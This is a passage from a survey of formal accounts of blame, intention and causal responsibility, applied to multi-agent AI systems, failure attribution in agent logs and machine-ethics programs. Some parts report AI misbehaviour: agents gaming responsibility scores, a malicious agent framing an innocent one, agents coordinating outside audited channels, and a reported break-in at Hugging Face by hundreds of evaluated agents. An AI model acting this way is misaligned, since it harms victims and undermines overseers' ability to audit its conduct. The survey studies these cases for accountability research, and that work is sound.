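Their measure compares the action *a* with an alternative *a′*. Let δ be the amount by which *a* makes the bad outcome more likely than *a′* would, or 0 if it does not. If c is the cost of an action to the agent, the degree of blameworthiness relative to *a′* is:

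$$\delta\times\frac{N-\max\big(c(a')-c(a),\,0\big)}{N}$$

The overall degree is the highest value across the alternatives. N is larger than the cost of any available action, and a larger N gives cost less influence.

Suppose Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, but did nothing, and Tom died. Bob's choice raised the probability of Tom's death from 0 to 1, so δ is 1, but we would not normally blame him. If the sacrifice would have cost him 90 units, his blameworthiness is 0.1 when N is 100 and 0.91 when N is 1,000. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the choice of N is somewhat subjective, and in this case the result depends almost entirely on it.

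The measure applies to particular outcomes. In another example, six people will die if an agent does nothing. If she pulls a lever, five will still die, but the sixth person's probability of dying falls to 0.2. If she does nothing, her degree of blameworthiness is 0 for the five deaths and, ignoring cost, 0.8 for the sixth.

Since blameworthiness depends only on what the agent could expect beforehand, an assassin who misses is as blameworthy as one with the same beliefs who hits. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore treat actual causation as a separate component of moral responsibility. They cite experiments by Cushman (2008) in which people judged how wrong an act was mainly by the agent's state of mind, but also considered what the act had caused when deciding on punishment.

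The third ingredient is intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if she would have had no reason to act if that outcome were going to happen anyway. Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus is having lunch with Sibella. Rufus is ahead of Louis in line for an inheritance. Louis would not risk prison by planting the bomb if Rufus were going to die anyway, so he intends Rufus's death. He does not intend Sibella's death, because he would plant the bomb even if she were going to die anyway.

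This rough version fails if Louis wants both of them dead. Settling either death alone leaves him a reason to plant the bomb, so the rough version would imply that he intends neither. Under the full definition, he intends every outcome in the smallest group that, once settled together, would remove his reason to act.

A finding of intent, like a causal finding, depends on the choice of variables. Suppose the side track in the trolley problem loops back to the main track, so that the trolley spares the five people only because it hits the man on the loop. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the man's death, the person who pulls the lever counts as intending the collision but not the death. If one variable covers both, she counts as intending the death. A programmer could therefore change the finding by merging the two variables.

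### Putting causation and belief together

Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, combines causation and belief in a single definition, which leaves out intention and cost. An agent is responsible for an outcome if three conditions hold:

- **Control.** She had control over her action.
- **Causation.** The action caused the outcome.
- **Belief.** She believed that she could have avoided being responsible by acting differently.

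The last condition is circular until we say what avoiding responsibility involves. The philosophers Braham and van Hees look at whether the agent minimised the probability of *causing* the outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure uses the probability of the outcome itself.

Beckers tests the two answers on a bomb that explodes if either of two switches is on. An assassin believes there is a 0.6 chance that his colleague will turn on the first switch, and he turns on the second. Because of the wiring, his switch sets off the bomb only if the first is off, so he has a 0.4 chance of causing the explosion. If he had left his switch off, an extra detonator would have worked whenever the first switch was on, and he would have had a 0.6 chance of being one of the causes. Turning on his switch therefore minimises his probability of causing the explosion, even though it makes the explosion certain.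 Beckers concludes that the probability of the outcome must take priority.

But the probability of the outcome is not enough either. Suppose every member of a firing squad has a live bullet and is certain that the others will shoot. None of them believes that his own shot makes the death more likely, so none would be responsible, which Beckers finds unacceptable. His belief condition is therefore met in either of two ways:

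1. The action made the outcome more likely than some alternative would have.
2. The action made the outcome no more and no less likely than some alternative would have, but made it more likely that the agent would *cause* it.

The marksmen meet the condition in the second way, because each could have stayed out of the killing without making it more likely. The definition uses Beckers's counterfactual version of NESS for causation.

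He turns this into a degree by comparing the action with the best alternative, which is the one that makes the outcome least likely and, if several do so equally, also makes the agent least likely to cause it:

$$d=\Delta_{\text{outcome}}+\alpha\times\max(0,\Delta_{\text{cause}})$$

The two Δs are the increases in the probability of the outcome and in the probability of causing it, and α is the weight on the second. The assassin with the bomb has degree 0.4, since he raised the probability of the explosion by 0.4 and lowered the probability that he would cause it. Each marksman has degree α. A lone killer who was certain to succeed has degree 1 + α, so dividing by 1 + α gives a scale from 0 to 1.

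### What a machine can believe

All these measures except the degree of responsibility require the agent to have beliefs, in the form of probabilities for different causal models and circumstances. Beckers wants a definition that needs only a minimal notion of agency, so that it can apply to current AI systems. He treats an action as under a system's control if it results from the correct operation of the system's program, and he represents the system's beliefs by a probability distribution. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also give the agent a utility function and, when they define intention, assume that the agent maximises expected utility.

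These assumptions suit a planning program that stores an explicit model of its surroundings with a probability for each possibility, because we can read those probabilities from its memory. They are much less suited to a neural network that turns sensor readings directly into steering commands, because it may have no component that represents the probability of hitting a pedestrian. The papers take the probability distribution as given and do not explain how to extract it from such a network.

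The control condition has a similar gap. If a network has learned to steer badly, its program still runs as the engineers wrote it, so the system controlled the resulting crash by Beckers's standard, although most people would look first at its training.

The causal part of the inquiry does not depend on anyone's beliefs. In *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) study a simulated car that a neural network steers around obstacles. When the car crashes, they rerun the simulation with different obstacles removed to find a smallest set that is enough to produce the crash. They decide which obstacles to examine first using a version of Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, which they estimate by sampling because calculating it exactly would take too long. These estimates measure each obstacle's causal responsibility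 but do not support any conclusion about the car's blame.

One way to assess a machine's blame without reading its beliefs is to use the beliefs it *should* have had. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow this for people. A drunk driver may think an accident unlikely, but they would not judge him by that estimate. For a self-driving car, the standard could come from test results that were available before its release. This is probably more practical than looking for beliefs inside a network. But unlike a doctor, who can read the warnings he has ignored, a car usually depends on its manufacturer for better information, so if its estimates fall short of the standard, the fault may lie with the manufacturer.

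### How people assign responsibility

Psychologists have compared some of these formulas with people's judgments. In *Spreading the blame* by Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2010), participants and three computer players counted triangles in complex diagrams over repeated rounds of a game. Each participant played under one of three rules for turning the individual answers into a group result, and assigned responsibility to each player after every round. Their judgments varied with the rule. Of the models compared, Chockler and Halpern's predicted the judgments best.

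However, the formula does not account for the number of ways a person could have been decisive. Suppose a team wins if Ann succeeds and at least one of Bea and Cal also succeeds, and all three fail. Ann would have been decisive if either Bea or Cal had succeeded, whereas Bea would have been decisive only if Ann had succeeded. Each needed only one change to become decisive, so both have degree 1/2, but Ann had two ways of becoming decisive and Bea had one. *Finding fault* (Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2012) reports three experiments in which people's attributions were sensitive to the number of ways.

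They also found that people blame a player more for a loss if her complement succeeded than if her substitute did. Two players are complements if both must succeed for either to contribute, and substitutes if one success is enough. In the example, Ann is Bea's complement and Cal is her substitute, and the formula gives the same ordering. If only Ann succeeds, Bea's failure is decisive and has degree 1. If only Cal succeeds, Bea's failure has degree at most 1/3, because Ann would have had to succeed and Cal to fail for Bea to make a difference.

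Judgments of responsibility also depend on factors unrelated to who was decisive. In *Blame the Skilled* by Gerstenberg, Ejova and Lagnado (2011), participants judged teams of darts players who differed in skill. Poor throws drew more blame and less credit, but the players' skill also affected the ratings, and the formula 1/(k + 1) has no term for skill.

Expectations also matter. Beckers discusses a 2021 study by Kirfel and Lagnado of agents whose actions were typical or untypical of them. People held the agent who acted typically more responsible when either action was enough for the outcome, and the agent who acted untypically more responsible when both actions were needed. Beckers's degree of responsibility gives the same pattern for two assassins who both shoot, where one shoots 90% of the time, the other shoots 10% of the time, and each knows this about the other.

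| | Reliable assassin | Hesitant assassin |
|---|---|---|
| Either shot is enough | 0.9 + α | 0.1 + α |
| Both shots are needed | 0.1 + 0.1α | 0.9 + 0.9α |

In the first row, the reliable assassin expects his colleague not to shoot, so he expects his own shot to make a large difference. In the second row, he expects it to make very little difference, because he thinks his colleague's shot will be missing.

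These results support the formulas as descriptions of how people judge, but they are weaker evidence about how a machine *ought* to assign blame. For instance, it is doubtful that the hesitant assassin should be less responsible for a murder because he had a reliable colleague.

### Can a large group escape blame?

If ten people shoot a prisoner at the same instant and each bullet is enough to kill him, each shooter has degree of responsibility 1/10. With a thousand shooters, each has 1/1,000, even though each has done the same thing and the outcome is the same. A group could therefore apparently reduce its members' responsibility by recruiting more shooters.

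Blameworthiness can fall much further. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss fishermen who ruin a fishery because too many of them overfish. Suppose there are ten, the stocks collapse if more than two overfish, and all ten do. Each believes that every other fisherman has a 0.9 chance of overfishing, independently of the rest. A fisherman makes a difference only if exactly two of the other nine overfish, and the probability of that is

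$$\binom{9}{2}(0.9)^2(0.1)^7\approx 0.000003$$

His blameworthiness is therefore at most three in a million. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find it "somewhat disconcerting" that the figure can be so far below an equal share of 1/10.

The table compares the three measures, ignoring cost. In the first row each shooter is certain that the others will fire.

| | Degree of responsibility | Blameworthiness | Beckers's degree |
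|---|---|---|---|
| Ten shooters, each shot sufficient | 1/10 | 0 | α |
| Ten fishermen, three enough for collapse | 1/8 | 0.000003 | about α |
| A lone killer, certain to succeed | 1 | 1 | 1 + α |

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reply by treating the fishermen as a single agent. The group could have saved the fishery, so its blameworthiness is close to 1. Chockler and Halpern's measures could then help divide that blameworthiness among the members, though how to do this needs more research. The reply is convincing for a firing squad under one command, but less so for fishermen who have no way to reach a joint decision, because it is unclear that they could have chosen anything together.

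Chockler and Halpern note that in American tort law, by contrast, a defendant's responsibility does not decrease when another wrongdoer also caused the injury. If Suzy and Billy simultaneously break a bottle worth $100 and Billy has no money, the owner can recover the full $100 from Suzy. Suzy and Billy could use their degrees of responsibility, 1/2 each, to split the cost between themselves, but these do not limit what either owes the owner.

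Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for degree of responsibility. The measure depends on how many people could have dropped out without changing the result, not on how many took part. Each winning voter therefore has degree 1 in a 100–99 vote, just as in a 1–0 vote, even though the hundred may feel that they share the responsibility. To distinguish these two cases, Halpern was working on a measure based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result.

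Members of a group can also avoid responsibility because their acts do not count as causes. Beckers discusses an example by Rosenberg and Glymour in which a gang leader orders his followers to join him in a murder. They all shoot at once, and any one shot would have been enough. Under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, only the leader's decision is a cause. Nobody would have shot if he had not decided to, so his decision passes the but-for test by itself, and AC3 excludes any larger cause that includes a follower's shot. The followers therefore have degree 0. Under NESS, every shot is a cause. The two definitions disagree here even though the model is monotone, so their agreement in other monotone models must depend on the acts not influencing one another.

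Beckers's degree also falls when others take part. A lone killer has degree 1 + α, while a shooter who is certain that the others will fire has only α, however large the squad. Each shooter therefore keeps some responsibility if α is greater than 0. Beckers suggests that an AI system could try to avoid becoming responsible for harmful outcomes, and the choice of measure would affect how it did so. A system that minimised 1/(k + 1) would score lower by joining in a harm that many others were causing than by causing one alone, and it could lower its score further by persuading more people to take part. By Beckers's degree, joining in would also score lower than acting alone, but once the harm was certain to happen anyway, extra participants would make no difference. With a positive α, the system could then lower its score only by staying out of the harm.

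## Harms involving several artificial agents

Three warehouse robots drive onto a loading platform that collapses under the weight of any two. If one had stopped short, the other two would still have brought the platform down, so no robot could have prevented the collapse alone. Any two could have prevented it by both stopping short. We therefore have to ask what groups of robots could have prevented, as well as what each robot could have prevented alone.

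The robots' strategies matter too. A strategy is a rule that fixes what an agent does in every situation it may face. Suppose B drives on only if A does. If A had stopped, B would have stopped too, and the platform would have held C's weight. A's act is now decisive, although all three robots did what they did before. The 2018 program would not detect this if B's driving on were represented simply as an action, because its alternative scenario repeats B's action whenever that action is still possible.

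### Turning a causal model into a game

Some researchers hold an agent responsible for an outcome if the agent caused it, while other researchers do so if the agent had a strategy to prevent it. Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025), in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, connect the two approaches by turning a structural causal model into a game. Each agent chooses the value of the variable it controls, and an agent whose variable depends on another agent's variable chooses after that agent.

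In their example, a car approaches an obstacle while the driver is distracted. The model has three agents:

- The driver brakes only if there is an obstacle and she is paying attention.
- The detector sends a signal if there is an obstacle.
- The driving assistant brakes if it receives a signal or the driver brakes.

The car hits the obstacle only if the driver and the assistant both keep driving. Here the driver keeps driving, the detector sends its signal, and the assistant brakes, so there is no collision.

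In the game, the driver and the detector choose first and the assistant chooses second, which gives eight possible endings. The model's equations give each agent a default strategy that depends on what the others have done. If the detector stays silent, the assistant keeps driving by default, and the car crashes. The detector therefore had a strategy that would have led to a collision if the others kept to their defaults. This agrees with the causal analysis, in which the signal was a but-for cause of the safe outcome.

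Kerkhove and colleagues' general result is that a group's choices are a but-for cause of an outcome if and only if the group had a strategy that would have prevented that outcome while everyone else followed their defaults. They extend this to the modified Halpern–Pearl definition by building the frozen variables into the game. If all the frozen variables are agents' choices, they can instead add those agents to the group.

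The equivalence as stated holds in only one direction. The driver and the detector could also have produced a collision together, if the detector had stayed silent and the driver had kept driving, as she did. By the stated result, their two choices together are a but-for cause of the safe outcome. But the proof does not check AC3, the condition that excludes unnecessary parts of a cause. AC3 rules out the pair because the detector's signal is a cause on its own.

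The game also requires us to know in advance which variables to freeze, and it covers one set of circumstances at a time. It is deterministic, so it cannot represent a robot whose brakes sometimes fail.

### Dividing responsibility among three robots

Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, allow both actions and strategies to have uncertain results. They adapt the NESS test to groups. Under their version, an agent is responsible for a harm if it belongs to a group whose strategies guarantee the harm, and the other members' strategies alone would not guarantee it.

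To measure how responsible each agent is, they first give every group J a value v(J). This is the lowest probability of harm that the agents outside the group could have achieved while the group kept to its actual strategies. They then divide responsibility by the Shapley value:

$$D_i=\sum_{J\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|J|!\,(n-|J|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(J\cup\{i\})-v(J)\big)$$

N is the set of all *n* agents. The formula gives the average amount by which each agent raises the value when agents are added to the group one at a time, taken over every possible order.

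The platform can serve as an example, although it does not come from their work. Suppose that A and B always stop when they try, but C has poor brakes and slides onto the platform half the times it tries to stop.

| Robots that drive on regardless | Lowest probability of collapse |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| A alone, or B alone | 0.5 |
| C alone | 0 |
| any two, or all three | 1 |

If only A drives on, B can stop, but C may slide onto the platform and bring it down. If only C drives on, A and B can both stop, and the platform holds. The next table shows how much each robot adds in each order.

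| Order | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, A, C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average** | **5/12** | **5/12** | **1/6** |

The shares add up to 1, unlike Chockler and Halpern's degrees, which are 1/2 for each robot if we compare only driving on with staying off the platform. In general, the shares add up to the probability of harm under the actual strategies minus the lowest probability the agents could have achieved together, so no agent bears responsibility for the unavoidable risk. In Mu and Najib's example, two vehicles meet at an icy junction and have a 0.12 chance of crashing even if both brake. If neither brakes, the shares are 0.64 for the vehicle that had the better chance of stopping and 0.24 for the other.

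Giving less responsibility to less capable agents is reasonable if they have no control over their limits. It is less reasonable for C, whose owner may have neglected the brakes. If the owner is responsible for C's share, neglecting the brakes would have reduced the owner's responsibility.

The Shapley value also depends on probabilities, not on what happened. If a robot chooses at random whether to drive on, its degree of responsibility is the same whichever it chooses. When Suzy's rock shatters the bottle before Billy's arrives, each child has a degree of 1/2, because either throw would have been enough. The Shapley value therefore cannot replace a causal trace, which would exclude Billy.

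### When a better choice earns more blame

In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) studied teams that make a series of decisions towards a shared goal. They found that assigning blame by the Shapley value does not always give agents an incentive to perform better.

Mu and Najib's version has the same problem. Suppose two robots carry a sheet of glass past a pillar. If both pass on the left, the glass is safe. If both pass on the right, it breaks half the time, and if they separate, it breaks 80% of the time. The second robot goes right. If the first robot goes left, its degree of responsibility is 0.15. If it also goes right, the risk falls from 80% to 50%, but its degree of responsibility rises to 0.25. The degree is lower for going left because that was the first robot's part of the best joint plan, even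 though the plan had already failed. A robot that minimised its own responsibility would therefore go left, and the glass would break more often.

Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a different rule, which avoids such incentives at the price of assigning less blame in total.

Mu and Najib want agents to consider responsibility when they choose, so each agent maximises its expected payoff minus a weight times its degree of responsibility. They calculate stable strategies for the two vehicles with a weight of 10, but their formulas give both vehicles a degree of 0 when neither brakes, which contradicts the earlier values of 0.64 and 0.24. If we apply their definition to the payoffs they list, the first vehicle always brakes, and the second never does unless the weight exceeds 24. The second vehicle gains a lot by not braking, and because its grip is poor, it bears little responsibility for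 the added risk.

### Finding the error in a log

These calculations require a list of the agents' options and the probability of each result. Nobody has such a list for agents built on language models, which generate each message or action based on the text they have received so far. After a failure, an investigator usually has only a log of what the agents wrote and did.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models can find the cause of a failure in logs of the agents' work. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents that tried to answer real-world questions. Three experts spent a total of about 84 hours labelling the agent most responsible for each failure and the step where it went wrong. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels and settled these by discussion.

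The experts were looking for the decisive error. Zhang and colleagues call an error decisive if correcting it would have turned failure into success, and they select the earliest if there are several. In the corrected run, everything before the error stays the same, and later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness".

This last condition can lead the definition to identify the wrong agent. Suppose one agent makes a harmless spelling mistake at step 2 and another makes a fatal calculation error at step 9. Correcting step 2 and then ensuring that all later actions are correct also removes the fatal error. Read literally, the definition makes the spelling mistake decisive, and because it came first, the agent that made it is the culprit. The experts presumably used better judgment, but if so, their labels do not follow the definition.

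A language model acting as judge either read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly split the log and kept the half it judged to contain the mistake. The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent responsible and 14.2% for identifying the step, and some methods did worse than random guessing. On logs from a hand-designed system, the best accuracy for the step was 8.77%.

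Newer judges do somewhat better. In *ReCast* (2026), step-by-step judges built on three 2026 models identified the correct step in 11% to 32% of cases on Who&When and a second benchmark. Du and Chen used an older open model on Who&When and identified the correct step in 26% to 34% of cases and the correct agent in 41% to 51%. In these tests, judges that only read the log still missed the step in about two thirds of cases at best.

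The difficulty may arise partly because Who&When and a later benchmark, *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), allow only one culprit for each failure. Du and Chen found that in 58.7% of the Who&When logs, an agent meant to check or coordinate the others stayed silent through the decisive error, while another agent was labeled the culprit. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead requires all the steps that led to a failure, with reasons. A language model scores those reasons, and two other models ranked the competing systems similarly. This agreement makes the ranking less arbitrary but does not show that the reasons are correct.

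### What a replay can establish

A judge that reads a log has to guess what would have happened if a step had been different. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that an investigator should instead change the step and let the system continue from there. Elimelech and colleagues could do this with their simulated car because they assumed that only the environment varied between runs.

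Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same run can end differently with nothing changed. The tool described in *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) therefore has the same model regenerate a step and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. Continuing from that step also regenerates every later one, so a change in the outcome may come from any of them. The tool has a rule for handling this and uses the Shapley value for steps that interact. The paper tests the tool on artificial failures whose causes were known.

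Du and Chen distinguish two situations. If an investigator can fix the model, the random seeds and the simulated environment, a replay shows exactly what the system would have done. Even then, the replays must run one at a time, because processing several together changes how the computer rounds numbers. If the system runs on somebody else's servers, the investigator can only compare how often it fails. Their rule reports a cause only if

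$$\hat q_0-\hat q_1\ \ge\ \delta+2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

Here $\hat q_0$ is the failure rate in *n* replays of the original run, and $\hat q_1$ is the rate in *n* replays without the suspected cause. δ is the smallest reduction that counts, and α is the accepted probability of a false report. With δ = 0.1 and α = 0.05, the failure rate has to drop by about 40 percentage points with 100 replays of each kind, or 19 points with 1,000. With ten, the required drop is more than 100 points, which is impossible.

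Passing this test shows that the step raised the probability of failure, but not that it caused the failure in the log. Suppose a system fails in 60% of replays with a misleading instruction and in 20% without it. At least two thirds of the failures that follow the instruction depend on it, but the replays cannot show whether the recorded failure is one of them. Reusing the original random seed does not solve this problem, because the model samples from different probabilities once the instruction changes, and the same random number may select an unrelated word.

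### Signed messages and registered duties

An investigator can narrow this gap by tracing which messages led to which actions. Du and Chen's auditing system, Audita, requires agents to record these links as they work. Each agent signs its messages with a secret key, cites the messages it is acting on and declares the effect it intends. The system seals the record in batches so that later changes can be detected.

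After a harm, Audita uses the declared effects to remove preempted messages, applies the modified Halpern–Pearl test to the rest, and confirms each cause by replay. It then calculates each agent's degree of responsibility using Chockler and Halpern's definition. The report on each agent has separate entries for its duties, any breach of them, its causal role and the harm. This resembles Wright's division between wrongful conduct and causation, and it lets Audita report that an agent broke a rule but made no difference to the harm.

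However, the causal part also depends on norms, because an omission enters the model only if a registered duty required the missing message. This excludes the equivalents of Alice's neighbours, but it also lets whoever registers the duties decide which omissions can be causes.

The guarantees depend on three assumptions: the system can be replayed exactly, agents influence one another only through recorded messages, and nobody steals a key. These assumptions allow for malicious agents. In one attack, an agent sends a harmful command only if a chosen second agent has sent its usual message, and otherwise behaves well. The second agent's innocent message then passes the but-for test. No record can prevent this, because the harm would not have happened without that message.

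Audita protects the colleague by finding an agent culpable only if its own signed conduct broke a duty. Du and Chen state this as a theorem, though it follows almost directly from their definition of culpability. Under a second, more informative theorem, if attackers increase an innocent agent's involvement by departing from their registered policies, a replay can identify a smallest set of departures responsible for the increase. The audit can therefore examine the attacker's strategy as well as its harmful command. In 600 simulated attacks of this and a related kind, the innocent agent's degree rose to 1 every time, but Audita never found it culpable and always named the attacker.

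Deleting a message makes responsibility uncertain but does not prove anyone innocent. If two commands were each enough to cause a harm, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If somebody deletes one, Audita reports the other's degree as between 1/2 and 1 and names the author of the missing message. Because agents can follow every rule and still make honest mistakes, no standard based only on an agent's messages and inputs can both clear everyone who followed the rules and catch every wrong answer that caused harm.

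### How well Audita performed

Du and Chen tested Audita on a group of language-model agents solving school mathematics problems. A planner divided the work, three solvers produced answers, an aggregator combined them and a verifier checked the result. The error below is the total difference between the reported degrees of responsibility and the correct ones.

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 0.589 |
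| Changing one step at a time | 0.408 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 |
| Audita, with access to the correct answers | 0.170 |
| Audita, without the correct answers | 0.159 |

In 138 of the 145 failures, a solver and the aggregator were jointly responsible, so any method that named one culprit was bound to miss the other. (The paper gives the share as 95% to 98% across three sets of cases, but in one set it was 43 of 47, or 91%.)

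They also built CulpaBench, a set of simulated accidents based on 42 public records of robot accidents. Audita made no errors on its main test cases. In 300 accidents that were nobody's fault, it blamed nobody, whereas the language-model judges named a culprit in every run, even though the prompt allowed "none" as an answer.

These results overstate Audita's accuracy, because the correct degrees come from the same definition of responsibility that Audita uses, including its treatment of duties. Without the duties, Audita did no better on the mathematics problems than the method of changing one step at a time. With the smallest of three language models, the Shapley value had an error of 0.041, compared with 0.111 for Audita. Changing only the standard for a breach reversed 69.8% of the findings of culpability. On the Who&When logs, which nobody can replay, a reduced version of Audita named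 the right agent 41% of the time, no better than the judges.

The work is a preprint, and all its quantitative evidence comes from simulations, not physical robots or commercial systems. In the experiments, when the assumptions failed because agents moved 31% of their coordination outside the recorded channel, Audita missed 0.157 of the responsibility but did not assign responsibility to anyone wrongly.

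### Redundancy among hundreds of agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. Suppose, for illustration, that any 100 of the 700 would have been enough. No single agent could have prevented the break-in by staying out, but any 601 could have done so together. Each agent's degree of responsibility would be 1/601, and its Shapley share would be 1/700. If the attack had needed all 700, each agent's degree of responsibility would be 1, because any one of them could have prevented it, but its Shapley share would still be 1/700.

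## Using causal findings to judge whether an action is permissible

An agent can be fully responsible for a death and still have acted permissibly. Someone who pulls the lever in the trolley problem causes one death, but most people accept this because it saves five others. Most people object to pushing an onlooker off a footbridge so that his body stops the trolley, although one death again saves five. A program can distinguish the two acts only if it has information about how the death and the rescue are connected, and an ethical principle under which that connection matters.

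### From a simulation to a verdict

In 2017, Berreby and colleagues divided the work of judging whether an action is permissible among four models. The group later named this design Action-Causality-Ethics (ACE). Sarmiento and colleagues want to build it into artificial agents as a supervisor that keeps their actions within ethical limits.

| Model | Takes in | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Action model | the chosen acts, the initial situation and the rules for events | a record of what occurs and what holds at each moment |
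| Causal model | that record and the rules for events | the causal trace |
| Model of the Good | a list of rights or values | a score for each event |
| Model of the Right | the causal trace and, for most principles, the scores | a verdict on each act |

The action and causal models contain no ethics. The model of the Good evaluates events using either rights or values. With rights, an event that involves people is bad if it violates a right and good otherwise. With values, an event is good if it displays a value such as helpfulness and bad if it displays the opposite. The program multiplies together the number of people affected, a weight for their group, and a weight for the right or value. The model of the Right then applies a principle and permits every act the principle does not forbid.

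Principles differ in the causal facts they need:

| Principle | Forbids an act if | Causal facts needed |
|---|---|---|
| A code against killing | it leads to a killing | whether the act led to that event |
| Act utilitarianism | another available act has better consequences overall | all the consequences of every available act |
| Kant's formula of humanity | it treats a person merely as a means | whether something that affected the person helped to achieve the goal |
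| Double effect | it breaks one of four conditions | all the act's consequences, and whether a bad one led to a good one |

For act utilitarianism, a list of consequences is enough. Kant's formula and the doctrine of double effect also require the links *between* the consequences. The doctrine, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, permits an act with a good and a bad effect if it meets four conditions:

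1. The act itself is good or neutral.
2. The bad effect is not a means to the good one.
3. The agent intends only the good effect.
4. The good effect is at least as great as the bad one.

### The switch and the footbridge

The 2015 program by Berreby and colleagues models both trolley cases in one situation. A train starts on section 0 of the main track, with five people on section 4. One person is walking on section 3 of a side track, and an onlooker stands on a bridge. The agent can either switch the train to the side track or push the onlooker onto section 2 of the main track.

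Switching sends the train along the side track, where it hits the walker at time 4. After the push, the train hits the onlooker at time 2 and stops. The program classifies a crash as bad because it kills someone. The deciding rule forbids an act that leads to one bad event which prevents another. The crash with the onlooker takes the train off the main track, which prevents the crash with the five. The crash with the walker prevents nothing, because the train had already left the main track.

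| Condition | Switch | Push |
|---|---|---|
| The act is not bad in itself | met | met |
| The bad effect is neither a means nor intended | met | broken |
| The good effect is at least as great | met: one dies, five live | met: one dies, five live |

The solver returns a single answer set, in which the agent uses the switch. This agrees with most people's judgments. If the five people are on the side track and the one person is on the main track, the program forbids using the switch.

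However, the verdict on the push depends on how the crash is encoded. Here it is a single event that both stops the train and kills the onlooker. If we instead encode the crash as stopping the train and injuring him, with his death as a separate automatic event that follows, then the crash violates nobody's right to life and the death prevents nothing. The rule no longer applies, so the program permits the push. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, because an agent can always claim to have used only the crash and not the resulting death.

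The program also has no separate test for intention. Berreby and colleagues argue that using an event as a means amounts to intending it, and that an unintended side effect cannot be a means. But an agent can intend a harm that is not a means to anything good. Someone who pulls the lever because he hates the walker breaks the third condition, but the program permits his act. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, instead formalise the doctrine in a modal logic that can express what agents believe and intend. They also cover a stricter version, the doctrine of triple effect.

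Two of the four rules about means, as printed, can never apply, because each requires the agent to have prevented a good event that itself caused or prevented something. A prevented event never occurred, so in this program it has no effects. The test therefore misses cases where an agent achieves something good by stopping somebody's rescue.

The rule for the fourth condition compares bad and good events in pairs instead of adding them up. An act that killed six people in three collisions, two in each, to save five from a single collision would pass, because no collision it caused was worse than the one it prevented.

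### Three treatments

The 2017 paper replaced the paired comparison with a total and applied its principles to a medical case in which a doctor can give 100 patients one of three experimental treatments. The third treatment, Gamma, cures 50 patients and kills 30, and 30 of the cures depend on organs from the patients it kills.

| | Alpha | Beta | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cured | 15 | 30 | 50 |
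| Killed | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Unchanged | 65 | 45 | 20 |
| Score if curing is good and killing is bad | −5 | 5 | 20 |
| Score if violating the right to life is bad and everything else is good | 60 | 50 | 40 |

Act utilitarianism permits only Gamma under the first scoring and only Alpha under the second, which counts patients left unchanged by the treatment as good results, although the causal trace is the same in both cases. Double effect permits Beta under both scorings. It forbids Gamma under both because one of its rules rejects any act in which a bad consequence leads to a good one, and here killing leads to cures. It also forbids Alpha under the first scoring because Alpha does more harm than good.

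This version has no relation for prevention, so it would handle the trolley problem badly. The one death counts as a consequence of pulling the lever, but the survival of the five does not count as a benefit because it is not an event. The program would therefore calculate that both the switch and the push do more harm than good, and forbid both. A programmer could avoid this by adding an event in which the five reach safety. The later NESS version needs a similar workaround because it does not yet cover prevention.

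The 2017 rule for Kant's formula forbids any act that leads to an event involving people that the agent was not aiming at, without checking whether anyone is used as a means. It forbids all three treatments because the doctor does not aim at the resulting deaths. It would also forbid a treatment that cured 99 patients and left one unchanged, because the program counts having no effect on a patient as an event involving that patient.

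### Means and ends in HERA

*The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) introduced a software library for hybrid ethical reasoning agents, or HERA. Like ACE, it lets a programmer apply several principles to the same description of a situation, and the survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) puts the two systems in the same category. HERA uses a structural causal model instead of an action language, and the but-for test instead of a causal trace.

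Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, add the people involved, the goals of each act, and a list of which acts and consequences affect whom for better or worse. An act treats someone as an end if one of its goals affects them positively and none affects them negatively. Anyone it treats as a means, it must also treat as an end. Lindner and Bentzen offer two readings of "means":

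- On the first reading, the act treats a person as a means if it brings about something that affects her, and that in turn brings about a goal.
- On the second, it treats a person as a means if any of its consequences affects her.

Pulling the trolley lever is permissible on the first reading, because the five would survive even if the person on the side track did too. It is impermissible on the second reading, because that person is affected and gains nothing from the goal. The 2017 rule by Berreby and colleagues is closer to the second reading.

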